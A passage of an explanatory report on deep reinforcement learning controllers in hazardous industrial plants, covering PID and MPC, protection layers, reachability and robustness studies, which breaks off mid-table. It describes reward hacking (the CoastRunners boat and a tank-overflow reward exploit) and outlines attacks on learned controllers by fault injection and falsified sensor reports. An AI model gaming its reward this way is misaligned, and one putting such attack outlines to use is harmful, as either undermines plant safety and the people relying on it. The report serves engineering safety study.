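# Deep reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical industrial systems: assurance and safe design

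## What is a learned controller, and what already keeps a plant safe?

A deep reinforcement learning controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error to operate equipment such as valves, pumps and heaters, instead of following equations an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm tries out actions, receives a numerical score for their results, and adjusts the network so that actions with good scores become more likely. "Deep" means that the network has several layers. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to use the method on polymerisation, crystallisation, bioreactors and supply chains.

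Engineers call the machine or process under control the plant. The plant and the computers, sensors, networks and actuators that run it make up a cyber-physical system. Some plants hold enough fuel, heat or pressure to kill people when control fails. Such plants existed long before learned controllers did. A learned controller therefore has to fit in with the conventional controllers operators already have, which work rather well, and with the separate layers of protection for when those controllers fail.

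### The control loop, and a tank

Every controller in this field works in a loop. A sensor measures the plant, the controller computes an action from the measurement, an actuator carries out the action, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again.

A small example will serve throughout. A tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres, and its level must stay between 1 and 4 metres. Liquid flows in at a rate that nobody controls, somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03 cubic metres per second. An outlet valve can pass anything from 0 to 0.04. The controller sets the valve once every 10 seconds. Ten seconds of flow spread over 2 square metres gives

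next level = level + 5 × (inflow − outflow)

so the level can rise by at most 0.15 m in one step (full inflow, valve shut) and fall by at most 0.15 m (lowest inflow, valve wide open). From the middle of the band, at 2.5 m, a shut valve and full inflow bring the tank to its upper limit in ten steps, or 100 seconds.

A real tank drains more slowly as it empties. Christensen, Ritschel and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System*, model a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks in which the outflow grows with the square root of the level. The example leaves this out to keep the arithmetic short.

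### PID control

The standard industrial controller is the PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. It works on the error e, the gap between the measured value and the desired one (the setpoint), and adds up three terms:

u = kP·e + kI·∫e dt + kD·de/dt

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to the sum of past errors, and the third, the derivative term, to the direction the error is heading. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used this formula. The derivative term is often missing. Of the controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% had only the first two terms.

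The tank shows why the integral term matters. Suppose the setpoint is 2.5 m and a purely proportional controller passes 0.02 m³/s at the setpoint, plus another 0.02 m³/s for every metre above it. If the inflow rises to 0.03 m³/s and stays there, the level climbs until the outflow matches the inflow at 3.0 m, then stays half a metre too high. With an integral term, the remaining error keeps accumulating and opening the valve further, so the level can settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray prove that this holds even for nonlinear plants, provided the plant settles.

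The formula does not include the 4 m limit. A PID controller holds the level near 2.5 m, and the tank stays within its limits as a by-product.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) includes the plant's limits explicitly in its calculations. At every step, a computer uses a mathematical model of the plant to search for the sequence of future actions predicted to best meet the control objective within those limits. For the tank, it might search for the next twenty valve settings that keep the predicted level as close as possible to 2.5 m and always between 1 and 4 m. It applies the first setting, discards the other nineteen, measures the level again and repeats the search.

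Christensen and colleagues compared a well-tuned PID system with two versions of MPC on their physical rig. MPC was clearly better at following setpoint changes it had been given in advance, but only slightly better at handling disturbances. In simulations where all three controllers had only the current setpoint, the PID system tracked slightly better than MPC. Most of MPC's advantage came from knowing setpoint changes in advance, and anyone who claims that a new controller beats a PID loop should have to state what information it has that the loop lacks.

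MPC also depends on its model. Christensen and colleagues note that a mismatch between the model and the plant can leave the process off its setpoint unless the designer adds a correction. MPC has to finish its search before the next action is due, which gets difficult when the plant is highly nonlinear or the choices are discrete.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats this loop as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines such a process by its possible states, its possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the tank, the state is the level and the action is the outflow. But if high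 inflow tends to persist, the level alone is not enough, and the state must also include recent inflow.

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. A reward r is the score for a single step; for the tank it could be minus the squared distance from 2.5 m. The discounted return adds up all rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and 10-second steps, a reward 1,000 seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The value function is the return to expect, on average, from a given state s under policy π:

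V(s) = E[G, starting from s and following π]

A close relative, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a first. For the best possible policy, Q obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. Bloor and colleagues write all this with costs to minimise, as control engineers do, and the mathematics is the same with the sign flipped. Anyone who knew Q exactly would have the best policy too: in each state, take the action with the highest Q.

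Deep reinforcement learning approximates Q with a neural network. The network starts with random weights and outputs an estimate of Q for each available action. The training program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, and it stores each result as a record of state, action, reward and next state. It then draws batches of old records, computes a target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) for each from the current estimates, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's output. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. A valve that can take any position needs a variation called the actor-critic method, in which one network, the critic, estimates Q, and another, the actor, outputs the valve position and becomes the policy after training. Training moves the actor's weights in whatever direction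 raises the critic's estimate.

This training method needs random actions, which few plant managers would want on a real plant, so most training takes place in a simulator. It also optimises the reward exactly as written. With the squared-distance reward, a level of 4.0 m scores −2.25 and a level of 4.1 m scores −2.56, so crossing the safety limit lowers the score only slightly, like any other small move away from the target level.

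### What engineers hope to gain

Reinforcement learning is attractive mainly because it can work where nobody has a model fit for MPC. It learns from recorded transitions and needs no equations for the plant. If the transitions come from a simulator, somebody had to write it, but a simulator can be good enough to train on even if it is far too slow or messy for MPC to search through every ten seconds. Reinforcement learning also moves the heavy computation from operation to training, since a trained network takes very little time to run. Bloor and colleagues report one bioprocess study in which a policy, trained first on an approximate model and then on the true process, outperformed nonlinear MPC because it coped better with model error.

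That last result seems to fit a pattern. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, cite earlier work on adaptive cruise control in which reinforcement learning beat MPC when the model was badly wrong and roughly tied with it when the model was nearly right. They propose a test to run before anyone trains anything. It compares an ordinary MPC with an "oracle" MPC that knows every future disturbance, and averages the quantity

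1 − (oracle cost ÷ ordinary cost)

over many simulated runs. If the result is near zero, better knowledge would hardly help, and the engineer can stop there. Otherwise the test checks whether the model's prediction errors depend statistically on the state and the action. If they do not, the errors look like pure noise and there is little to learn. On their benchmarks the test was up to 21 times faster than trying reinforcement learning. It can only rule problems out: passing it is no promise that training will succeed.

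A learned controller has little to offer the tank if the inflow varies at random. If the inflow follows the cycle of a batch process upstream, a network could learn that cycle from data, but an engineer could also identify it and add it to the MPC.

Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself deliver zero steady-state error or guarantee stability, both of which process engineers take for granted. Partly for this reason, many designs keep the conventional controller. Some use learning to tune PID controllers or build the PID formula into the network. In others, the learned policy only chooses setpoints, and PID or MPC loops below it move the valves.

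### The layers of protection

Plants with dangerous contents have several layers of protection besides the controller. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists the usual layers in order. The basic process control system, which runs PID or MPC, keeps the process within normal limits. If the process leaves those limits, alarms alert the operators, who step in. If they fail to correct the problem, a safety instrumented system shuts the process down automatically. The next layer is physical relief that works without a computer, such as a valve or a disc that bursts under excess pressure. The last layers are passive barriers, such as a dike, and then the emergency services.

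*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for some of these layers, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) publishes screening values for others.

| Layer | On a tank | How often it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Basic process control | Controller moves the outlet valve | No better than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (HSE) |
| Alarms and operators | High-level alarm; operator cuts the feed | 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best (HSE) |
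| Safety instrumented system | Separate switch closes the feed | Depends on its safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 |
| Physical relief | Overflow pipe; relief valve on a pressure vessel | About 1 time in 100 for a relief valve (AIChE) |

A control system that fails once per 100,000 hours fails about once in eleven years. If operators miss one case in ten, the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred (an illustrative figure), all four fail together about once in a million years. Layers reduce risk this much only if they fail independently, because only then can their failure probabilities be multiplied.

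At Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in December 2005, a petrol tank's level gauge, alarms, automatic cut-off and containment wall all failed. According to the official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning while the tank was still filling. Staff relied on alarms, but all three took their reading from the stuck gauge. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and over 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six. The wall around the tank then leaked. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, thanks to the early hour.

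### Why the layer matters

Most proposals put the learned controller in the basic control layer or just above it, where it sends setpoints to ordinary loops. HSE treats failure of this layer as one way an accident can start, and does not count the layer as a protection. This helps learned controllers in one respect, because nobody has to trust them as the last line of defence. HSE also wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system. For the tank, this would mean giving the shutdown switch its own sensor and valve, neither of which the network can affect.

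But a poor controller can make the layers behind it act more often than they were designed to. Suppose a learned policy drives the tank towards overflow once a month, where the old controller did so once in eleven years. The layers behind it then face about 130 times as many demands. HSE distinguishes safety systems that must act at most once a year from those that must act more often, and measures their reliability differently. Even if operators catch nine in ten of the twelve excursions a year, the shutdown system still faces 1.2 demands a year. That puts it outside the category its designers probably assumed, even though the system itself has not changed.

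Nine in ten is also optimistic because the operator may have little time to respond. If the tank's alarm is set at 3.7 m, the valve is wrongly shut and the inflow is at its maximum, the level reaches 4 m two steps after the alarm, which gives the operator twenty seconds. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, raises the same concern in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written with eight other agencies from seven countries. The guidance urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and asks for a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. HSE's older text calls any learning system in direct control of a process "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

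A learned controller inside the safety instrumented system would pose a different risk, because its errors would disable a protection instead of triggering one. CISA warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and advises that large language models in particular should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such plants.

### Safe sets and control-invariant sets

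Most methods meant to make a learned controller safe depend on two definitions. The safe set contains all states that break no safety limit. For the tank, it is every level from 1 to 4 m.

A system that is in the safe set now may not stay there. A control-invariant set C is a part of the safe set that the controller can always keep the system inside. For every state x in C, at least one permitted action u keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in C for every disturbance w within the assumed range.

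The tank's whole safe set passes this test. At 4 m, opening the valve fully lowers the level by 0.05 to 0.15 m, depending on the inflow. At 1 m, shutting it raises the level by the same amounts. Between these limits, an outflow of 0.02 changes the level by at most 0.05 m. Within 0.05 m of a limit, opening the valve fully near 4 m or shutting it near 1 m keeps the level in the safe set. Passing the test means only that a safe action exists at every level, so a controller that shuts the valve at 3.9 m can still send the level to 4.05 m in one step.

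Now suppose the valve is slow, and its flow can change by only 0.01 m³/s per step. The state then consists of both the level and the valve position. If the valve starts shut and the inflow is 0.03 m³/s, opening the valve as fast as possible gives outflows of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 m³/s over the next three steps. The level rises by 0.10 m, then by 0.05 m, then stops rising. With the valve shut, the control-invariant set therefore ends at 3.85 m. A tank at 3.9 m is still inside the safe set, so a safety check based only on the current level would pass it, but if the inflow stays high the level will peak at 4.05 m whatever the controller does.

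## Why are industrial plants hard for a learned controller?

Industrial plants have many more variables than a level and a valve position, and some of their equipment switches on and off. The switching alone makes a plant hard to learn and analyse, even for someone who knows all its equations. In practice, nobody knows the equations exactly, and a plant rarely behaves exactly like the simulator in which its controller trained.

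### Smooth changes and sudden switches

A hybrid system has continuous parts, such as a level or a temperature, and discrete parts, such as a pump that is either on or off. Its usual mathematical description is the hybrid automaton. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995), in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, build one from these ingredients:

- a finite set of modes, such as "pump on" and "pump off"
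- a flow for each mode, usually a differential equation, which governs how the continuous variables change in that mode
- an invariant for each mode, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays there
- transitions between modes, each with a guard (the condition under which the switch can happen) and a reset (the values some variables take immediately afterwards)

Suppose a pump replaces the tank's outlet valve. It removes either 0.04 m³/s or nothing, and it needs 20 seconds to start. A simple rule starts the pump when the level reaches 3.5 m and stops it at 1.5 m. The automaton has three modes and two continuous variables, the level and a clock that times the start-up.

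| Mode | Change in level | Guard for leaving | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Rises 0.005 to 0.015 m/s | Level reaches 3.5 m (clock resets to 0) | Starting |
| Starting | Rises 0.005 to 0.015 m/s | Clock reaches 20 s | On |
| On | Falls 0.005 to 0.015 m/s | Level falls to 1.5 m | Off |

At full inflow the level rises another 0.3 m while the pump starts, so it peaks at 3.8 m and the rule is safe. Alur and colleagues analyze a similar tank, whose level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 inches per second with it off. Each switch takes two seconds to have an effect. Their monitor signals the pump to switch off at 10 inches and on at 5 inches, and they prove that the level stays between 1 and 12 inches.

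An automaton of this kind describes what can happen, but not how likely it is. Reinforcement learning also needs probabilities and a cost function. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, add both and call the result a hybrid Markov decision process. The controller chooses an action every P seconds. The action may change the state immediately, for example by switching the pump from "off" to "starting". A random hybrid system then runs for P seconds, and its final state is the next state s′. For the tank, P is 10 seconds and the randomness comes from the inflow. The plant can change mode several times between two decisions, before the controller can react.

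### The number of combinations

A modest section of a plant might have ten continuous variables and 20 devices that are either on or off. With each continuous variable rounded to 100 levels, the number of combinations is

100¹⁰ × 2²⁰ ≈ 10²⁰ × 10⁶ = 10²⁶

A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about three billion years.

A learning algorithm explores only a tiny part of such a space. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, trained each of their controllers for 200,000 steps on much smaller problems. In the plant above, a run of that length could visit at most one combination in 5 × 10²⁰. Most combinations never occur in operation, and a neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so the problem is less severe than this fraction makes it look. But the combinations that cause accidents are often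 rare. Suppose trouble arises only when the main pump fails to start, the standby pump is out for maintenance and a valve sticks, and each of these is true 1% of the time, independently. All three then coincide in one step out of a million, so a training run of 200,000 steps will probably not contain an example.

The number of combinations also limits testing. Testing each continuous variable at only its highest and lowest values, with every on/off combination, would take 2³⁰ tests, or about a billion. At one second per test, this would take 34 years and still miss failures that occur only between those extremes.

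Many exact analysis methods divide the state space into cells and work out which cells can follow which. Kazemi Mehrabadi (2023) points out in *Data-Driven Approaches for Formal Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this restricts such methods to small systems. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that computes shields for hybrid systems, also starts from such cells and merges neighbouring ones to keep the result compact.

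### Why jumps make learning harder

Deep reinforcement learning improves a network by making small changes to its weights, which works best when small changes have small effects. *Certifiable reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems*, by Coogan, Burden and Ratliff, explains that cyber-physical systems often lack this property. Trajectories that start close together may behave differently, and their outcomes generally do not vary smoothly with the state, parameters or control inputs.

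The tank's pump is a simple case. Suppose the controller checks the level every 10 seconds and the inflow is at its maximum. If a check finds 3.500 m, the pump starts and the level peaks at 3.80 m. If it finds 3.499 m, the pump doesn't start until the next check, when the level is 3.649 m. The level then peaks at 3.949 m, so a one-millimetre difference at the first check changes the peak by almost 15 centimetres.

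When a learning algorithm tunes the starting threshold, the peak level changes in jumps. If the tank starts at 2.5 m with full inflow, the level rises by 0.15 m between checks, eventually reaching 3.40, 3.55, 3.70 and 3.85 m. Any threshold above 3.40 m, up to and including 3.55 m, starts the pump at the same check and gives the same peak, 3.85 m. Just above 3.55 m the peak jumps to 4.00 m, and just above 3.70 m it jumps to 4.15 m, which is over the limit. Between the jumps, the slope is zero. An algorithm that measured the slope at 3.69 m would therefore treat the threshold as having no effect, although raising it by two centimetres would overflow the tank.

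Random actions are one way around this. If the policy starts the pump with a certain probability at each level, the average result over many runs changes smoothly with that probability, so there is a slope to follow. However, the estimate is noisier and takes more runs, and the average can hide a few bad outcomes. Jumps are also hard for the critic, because the usual neural networks compute continuous functions and can only approximate a jump with a steep ramp. The critic's estimates will tend to be worst close to the switching point, where the choice of action matters most.

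### What no algorithm can decide

The basic safety question about a hybrid automaton is whether it can ever get from its permitted starting states to a forbidden state. This is called the reachability problem, and the set of all states the system can get to is its reachable set. Alur and colleagues state that the problem is undecidable even for linear hybrid systems, in which each variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. This means that no algorithm can finish with the right answer for every such system.

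Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) show in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can be paused, makes it undecidable. The proof encodes a simple abstract computer in the automaton, so an algorithm for reachability would also determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. Stopwatches are common in industry, for example as counters of the hours a pump has run.

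The result rules out a general tool that always gives an answer, so existing tools have to restrict the type of system, limit the time period they check, or give approximate answers. A proof may still be possible for a particular plant, as it was for the tank, where a line of arithmetic was enough.

Henzinger and colleagues find a decidable class by restricting the system. Each variable's rate must stay within a fixed interval in each mode, and the variable must take a fresh value whenever that interval changes. The tank fails the second condition because its level carries over when the pump starts. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for automata with interval rates if no rate is negative, but undecidable if rates can have both signs. A tank that both fills and drains is therefore outside this decidable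 class too. For the decidable case, *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so in practice the worst cases quickly require too much computation.

Approximate methods can handle far more systems. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that limits both the time and the number of jumps, and lets the user choose a small tolerance δ. The method always returns one of two answers. "Safe" means that the system cannot reach a forbidden state within those limits, with no approximation. "δ-unsafe" means that it could reach one if the numbers in its description changed by up to δ. With a starting threshold of 3.70 m, the tank peaks at exactly 4.00 m, which is technically safe, but the method may call it δ-unsafe. An engineer would probably accept that answer, since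 a slightly higher inflow would overflow the tank.

Verifying a nonlinear system can take a lot of computing time, even when a guaranteed answer is possible in principle. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, compared five verification tools on nonlinear systems. For a chemical reaction with just three concentrations, the four tools that calculate the reachable set numerically took between 69 seconds and an hour and three quarters, depending on the tool and the reaction rates. Two of those four tools failed on a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables. The fifth tool, a theorem prover, took half a second to prove that the three concentrations in the chemical reaction always add up to the same total, because their rates of change cancel out. This result is narrower than the full reachable set, but it shows how much computing time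 a good argument can save. A neural network in the loop makes verification harder because its outputs must be bounded as well.

### What the simulator leaves out

Industrial plants are also hard to control because some of their state usually has no sensor. For example, when the tank with the slow valve is at 3.9 m with full inflow, a shut valve cannot open in time, but a valve already passing 0.02 m³/s can reach 0.03 m³/s in one step and hold the level. A controller that receives only the level has the same input in both cases, so its critic can only learn an average of the two. Adding past readings and actions to the input helps, but it also enlarges the space that training has to cover.

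Sensors also go wrong. Small random errors are fairly harmless on a slow tank, because the controller can average several readings. A stuck gauge, as at Buncefield, is much more dangerous. If the gauge sticks at 2.5 m while the outflow is 0.02 m³/s and the inflow is 0.03 m³/s, the level rises by 5 centimetres a step and reaches 4 m in five minutes. A PID controller would do no better, because the error it receives is zero. In a network with many sensor inputs, one stuck reading can also create a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, which makes the network's response hard to predict. Training with simulated faults can reduce this problem, but only for the faults that the designers thought to include.

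Delays make readings out of date. If the level measurement arrives 20 seconds late, the controller may receive 3.7 m when the level is already 4.0 m. A policy trained without the delay will open the valve too late, even if it performed well in the simulator. The latest reading also no longer fully describes the state, because it does not yet reflect the last two actions.

Wear and changes in raw material alter how strongly the plant responds to an action. A worn pump moves less liquid, and a thicker liquid drains more slowly through the same valve. With the proportional controller described earlier, the tank settles at 3.0 m when the inflow is at its maximum. If the valve passes only 80% of the commanded flow, the controller has to command 0.0375 m³/s to get 0.03, and the level settles at about 3.38 m instead. An integral term would correct this even if nobody knew the cause. A trained network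 with fixed weights has no such correction unless its designers provide one. Agyei and colleagues provided one by including the accumulated error among the network's inputs.

Together, these differences make up the simulator gap, the mismatch between the simulated plant and the real one. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) notes that even with an accurate simulator, the plant's parameters are difficult to identify, and some change over time. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new parameter values for each training run so that the policy learns to do well on average over the range. The wider the range, the harder it is to find a single policy that works everywhere in it, so engineers still need a fairly good idea of how far the real plant might differ from the simulated one.

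### How a policy leads itself astray

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. In much of machine learning, the shift is caused by something outside the model. For example, a diagnostic network may make more mistakes after a hospital buys a new scanner, but a mistake on one scan does not change the next patient's scan. A controller's actions, however, affect the conditions it faces next, so one error can make further errors more likely.

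Suppose a policy kept the level in the simulated tank between 2.0 and 3.0 m throughout the later part of its training, but the real valve passes only 80% of the expected flow. The level drifts to 3.38 m, where the policy has little or no training data, so the network has to extrapolate. Nothing in its recent training made it more likely to open the valve further than to close it a little. If it opens the valve, the level comes back down and nobody notices a problem. If it closes the valve, the level rises still further from the range covered in training.

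Success in training can make this worse, because a policy that controls the plant well rarely reaches extreme states. Three of the four learned controllers that Agyei and colleagues tested trained for 200,000 steps using a store of 100,000 past records. When such a store is full, new records usually replace the oldest ones. In that case, the store would end up with nothing from the first half of training, when control was worst and most of the large excursions happened. The final policy might well be less able to recover from an extreme level than an earlier version that was worse overall.

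### Trained controllers on changed plants

Some failures occur without any change in the plant. In one of Kazemi Mehrabadi's experiments, a policy learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart within set bounds. Of 50,000 simulated runs, 515 (about 1%) left the safe region. At that rate, a process that ran once an hour would break its limits about once every four days.

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked how far a plant can differ from the training system before a controller breaks a safety requirement. They describe the difference as a change in a few physical parameters, which for their simulated water tank are the inflow and outflow rates. They write the requirement in a formal language that gives each run a numerical margin. For the upper limit on this report's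 tank, the margin would be 4 m minus the highest level reached, and a negative value would mean a violation. A controller's tolerance is the largest set of parameter changes under which every possible run keeps a margin of at least zero.

Calculating that set exactly is infeasible, so the researchers search for the smallest change that causes a violation. An outer search selects a change in the parameters, an inner search looks for the worst run on the changed plant, and the outer search uses the result to select the next change. The researchers repeated the experiment three times on each of six systems, with up to 10,000 simulated runs each time, and found violations on all six. The controller for a simulated lunar lander was the most fragile, failing at a distance of 0.020 from its training conditions, and the water tank's controller was the most tolerant, at 0.296. The distances are on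 a normalised scale that depends on the range considered for each parameter, so comparisons between systems are only rough.

A search like this can prove that a controller is fragile but not that it is robust, because it may miss a smaller harmful change. One version of the search found smaller changes on some systems and missed them on others. Zhang and colleagues also give no matching figures for the PID and other conventional controllers they built for some of the same systems, so their results do not show how much of the fragility comes from learning and how much from the task.

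Agyei and colleagues trained controllers with four well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms and compared them with a classical controller with integral action, using the same cost function for all five. One test plant was a model of a chemical reactor whose output first moves in the wrong direction after each control action. The learned controllers responded faster, but much smaller changes in the plant could destabilise them. The classical controller had a gain margin of 40 decibels, so it would remain stable even if the plant responded 100 times as strongly as expected. The learned controllers' margins were between 1.83 and 2.51 decibels, so a response 23 to 34% stronger than expected would be enough to destabilise them. They also tolerated delays of only 0.7 to 1.61 seconds, compared with 1.70 seconds for the classical controller.

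All five controllers stayed stable when the researchers added a disturbance and measurement noise, and the learned controllers recovered faster. But that test did not make the plant respond more strongly, so it did not check the gain margin. Gain margin is a concept from linear control, and for a neural network it can only describe behaviour near one operating point. Even so, a margin of 23% is small for a plant where a change of feedstock can alter the response.

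Another of their tests favoured the learned controllers. The researchers gave a simulated underwater vehicle a large change of course, limited how far and how fast its rudder could move, and added noise, a disturbance and dynamics missing from the training model. The classical controller went into growing oscillations, while all four learned controllers reached the new course after overshooting it by 20 to 58%. The classical controller failed because its integral term kept accumulating error while the rudder was at its limit, a problem called windup. It apparently had none of the standard corrections for windup, so a conventional controller with such a correction might have passed.

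The most direct evidence on the simulator gap comes from tests on a small quadrotor drone. All five controllers had to follow a series of height changes, first in a simulation with a deliberately simple model and then on the real drone. The tracking error is the absolute error summed over time, with later errors weighted more heavily.

| Controller | Rise time, simulated | Rise time, real | Tracking error, simulated | Tracking error, real |
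|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.23 s | 0.30 s | 37.1 | 53.4 |
| DDPG | 0.20 s | 0.64 s | 39.3 | 63.1 |
| TD3 | 0.25 s | 0.62 s | 33.9 | 50.1 |
| PPO | 0.30 s | 0.60 s | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.21 s | 0.80 s | 47.6 | 58.7 |

All five controllers completed the flight on the real drone. The learned ones took two to four times as long to respond as they had in simulation, while the classical one slowed by less than a third. Tracking error rose for every controller except PPO, for which it fell slightly. TD3 tracked slightly better than the classical controller, and the other three learned controllers slightly worse. Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers were not significantly better than a simple one. Controlling a drone's height is also far easier than controlling most industrial processes, because it involves only two state variables and no switching equipment.

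### Corrupted memory and false readings

The disturbances in these tests were not targeted. A hardware fault can be worse if it hits a sensitive spot, and an attacker can search for one. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) reports on a simulated traffic-light controller that kept learning while it operated and stored its Q values in a table instead of a neural network. The researchers injected a single infinite value into a learning step, and vehicles then waited 148 times as long, although the fault had corrupted less than 4% of the table.

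One bad number may do so much damage because the update rule includes the highest Q value of the next state in each new Q value. An infinite entry can therefore spread to the states that lead to it, and the controller always prefers an action with an infinite value. A controller whose weights are fixed after training would not spread the error this way, which is one good reason to stop learning before operation. A version with three copies of the table and a majority vote corrected all the faults in the tests. It had no protection against errors in the shared inputs or the voting code, and an attacker could still make the device halt.

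An attacker may not need access to the controller to influence it. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh and Lazos, 2026) describes an attack on a deep reinforcement learning controller that relies on reports sent by vehicles. The attacker cannot see the network's weights and has only a partial view of the traffic. She trains a copy that imitates the controller, uses it to work out which false reports would influence the real controller, and sends those reports. She can only exaggerate the number of vehicles on her own approach to the junction, and only within set bounds. The attack still works when traffic demand differs by up to 20% in either direction.

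Traffic lights are an imperfect guide to chemical plants, because a plant's operator usually owns the sensors and an outsider would first have to get into the network. But the method isn't specific to traffic. It needs a controller whose behaviour an attacker can observe and at least one input she can falsify. In the tank, falsifying the level reading by a few centimetres around the pump's threshold would be enough to delay the pump's start by a whole step.

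### Scoring well for the wrong reasons

Sometimes the reward is the problem, even when the plant, the sensors and the training all work as intended. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

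The same thing could happen with the tank. Suppose the designers keep the squared-distance reward, charge 1 point for every step in which the pump runs to save electricity, and have the simulator end a run when the tank overflows. At average inflow the pump has to run half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, this costs a total of

0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50 points

plus a little for small deviations from 2.5 m. A policy that never starts the pump lets the level rise by 0.1 m per step, so the tank overflows after 16 steps. By then the squared distances have cost at most 15 points, and after that there are no more costs, because the run is over. The best-scoring policy is therefore to let the tank overflow. A programmer who ended the run at that point probably just wanted to save computing time.

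A penalty of 100 points for overflowing would reverse the ranking, but even a very large penalty does not guarantee a safe policy. Brorholt and colleagues trained a controller to keep a ball bouncing by deciding every tenth of a second whether to hit it. Each hit cost 1 point, and letting the ball come to rest cost 1,000. The learned strategy needed about 48 hits in two minutes and came close to the lowest expected cost, yet it was not safe. The controller gained nothing by dropping the ball, so this was not an exploit. Training had reduced the average cost without ruling out rare runs in which the ball came to rest.

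An explicit limit on the controller's output does not depend on the reward. Conventional designs often include one, such as a block that caps a motor's current or restricts how fast a valve can move. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) examined 62 controller models built in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. Half were conventional and half were AI-enabled, and 23 of the 31 AI-enabled models used deep reinforcement learning. Blocks that enforce limits had largely disappeared from the AI-enabled models, although the practitioners surveyed expected to find them. The designers apparently relied on training to teach the controller its limits. Many of the models come from research projects and example collections, so controllers in operating plants may well have more protection.

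## What must be shown before a learned controller may run a hazardous process?

Before a learned controller may run a hazardous process, the operator must convince safety engineers, and usually an independent assessor and sometimes a regulator, that the plant will be safe enough. Good results in a simulator are not sufficient. These reviewers apply functional safety standards developed for relays, sensors and hand-written software. The standards fit trained neural networks badly, though how badly depends largely on what the network does.

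### Safety functions and their grades

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical and computer-based safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both deal mainly with safety functions. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), repeats the IEC 61508 definition that a safety function is meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" when a specific hazardous event threatens. On the tank, one safety function could close the feed within 10 seconds once the level reaches 3.8 m. The level would then peak at 3.95 m, even at full inflow with the outlet shut.

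The work starts with a hazard analysis. In one common method, HAZOP, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were deviations such as too much flow, no flow or reverse flow. For each dangerous outcome, the team estimates how often it would occur with the existing protection and compares this with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the estimate is higher, a safety function has to reduce it to the tolerable frequency, and the size of the required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

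| SIL | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
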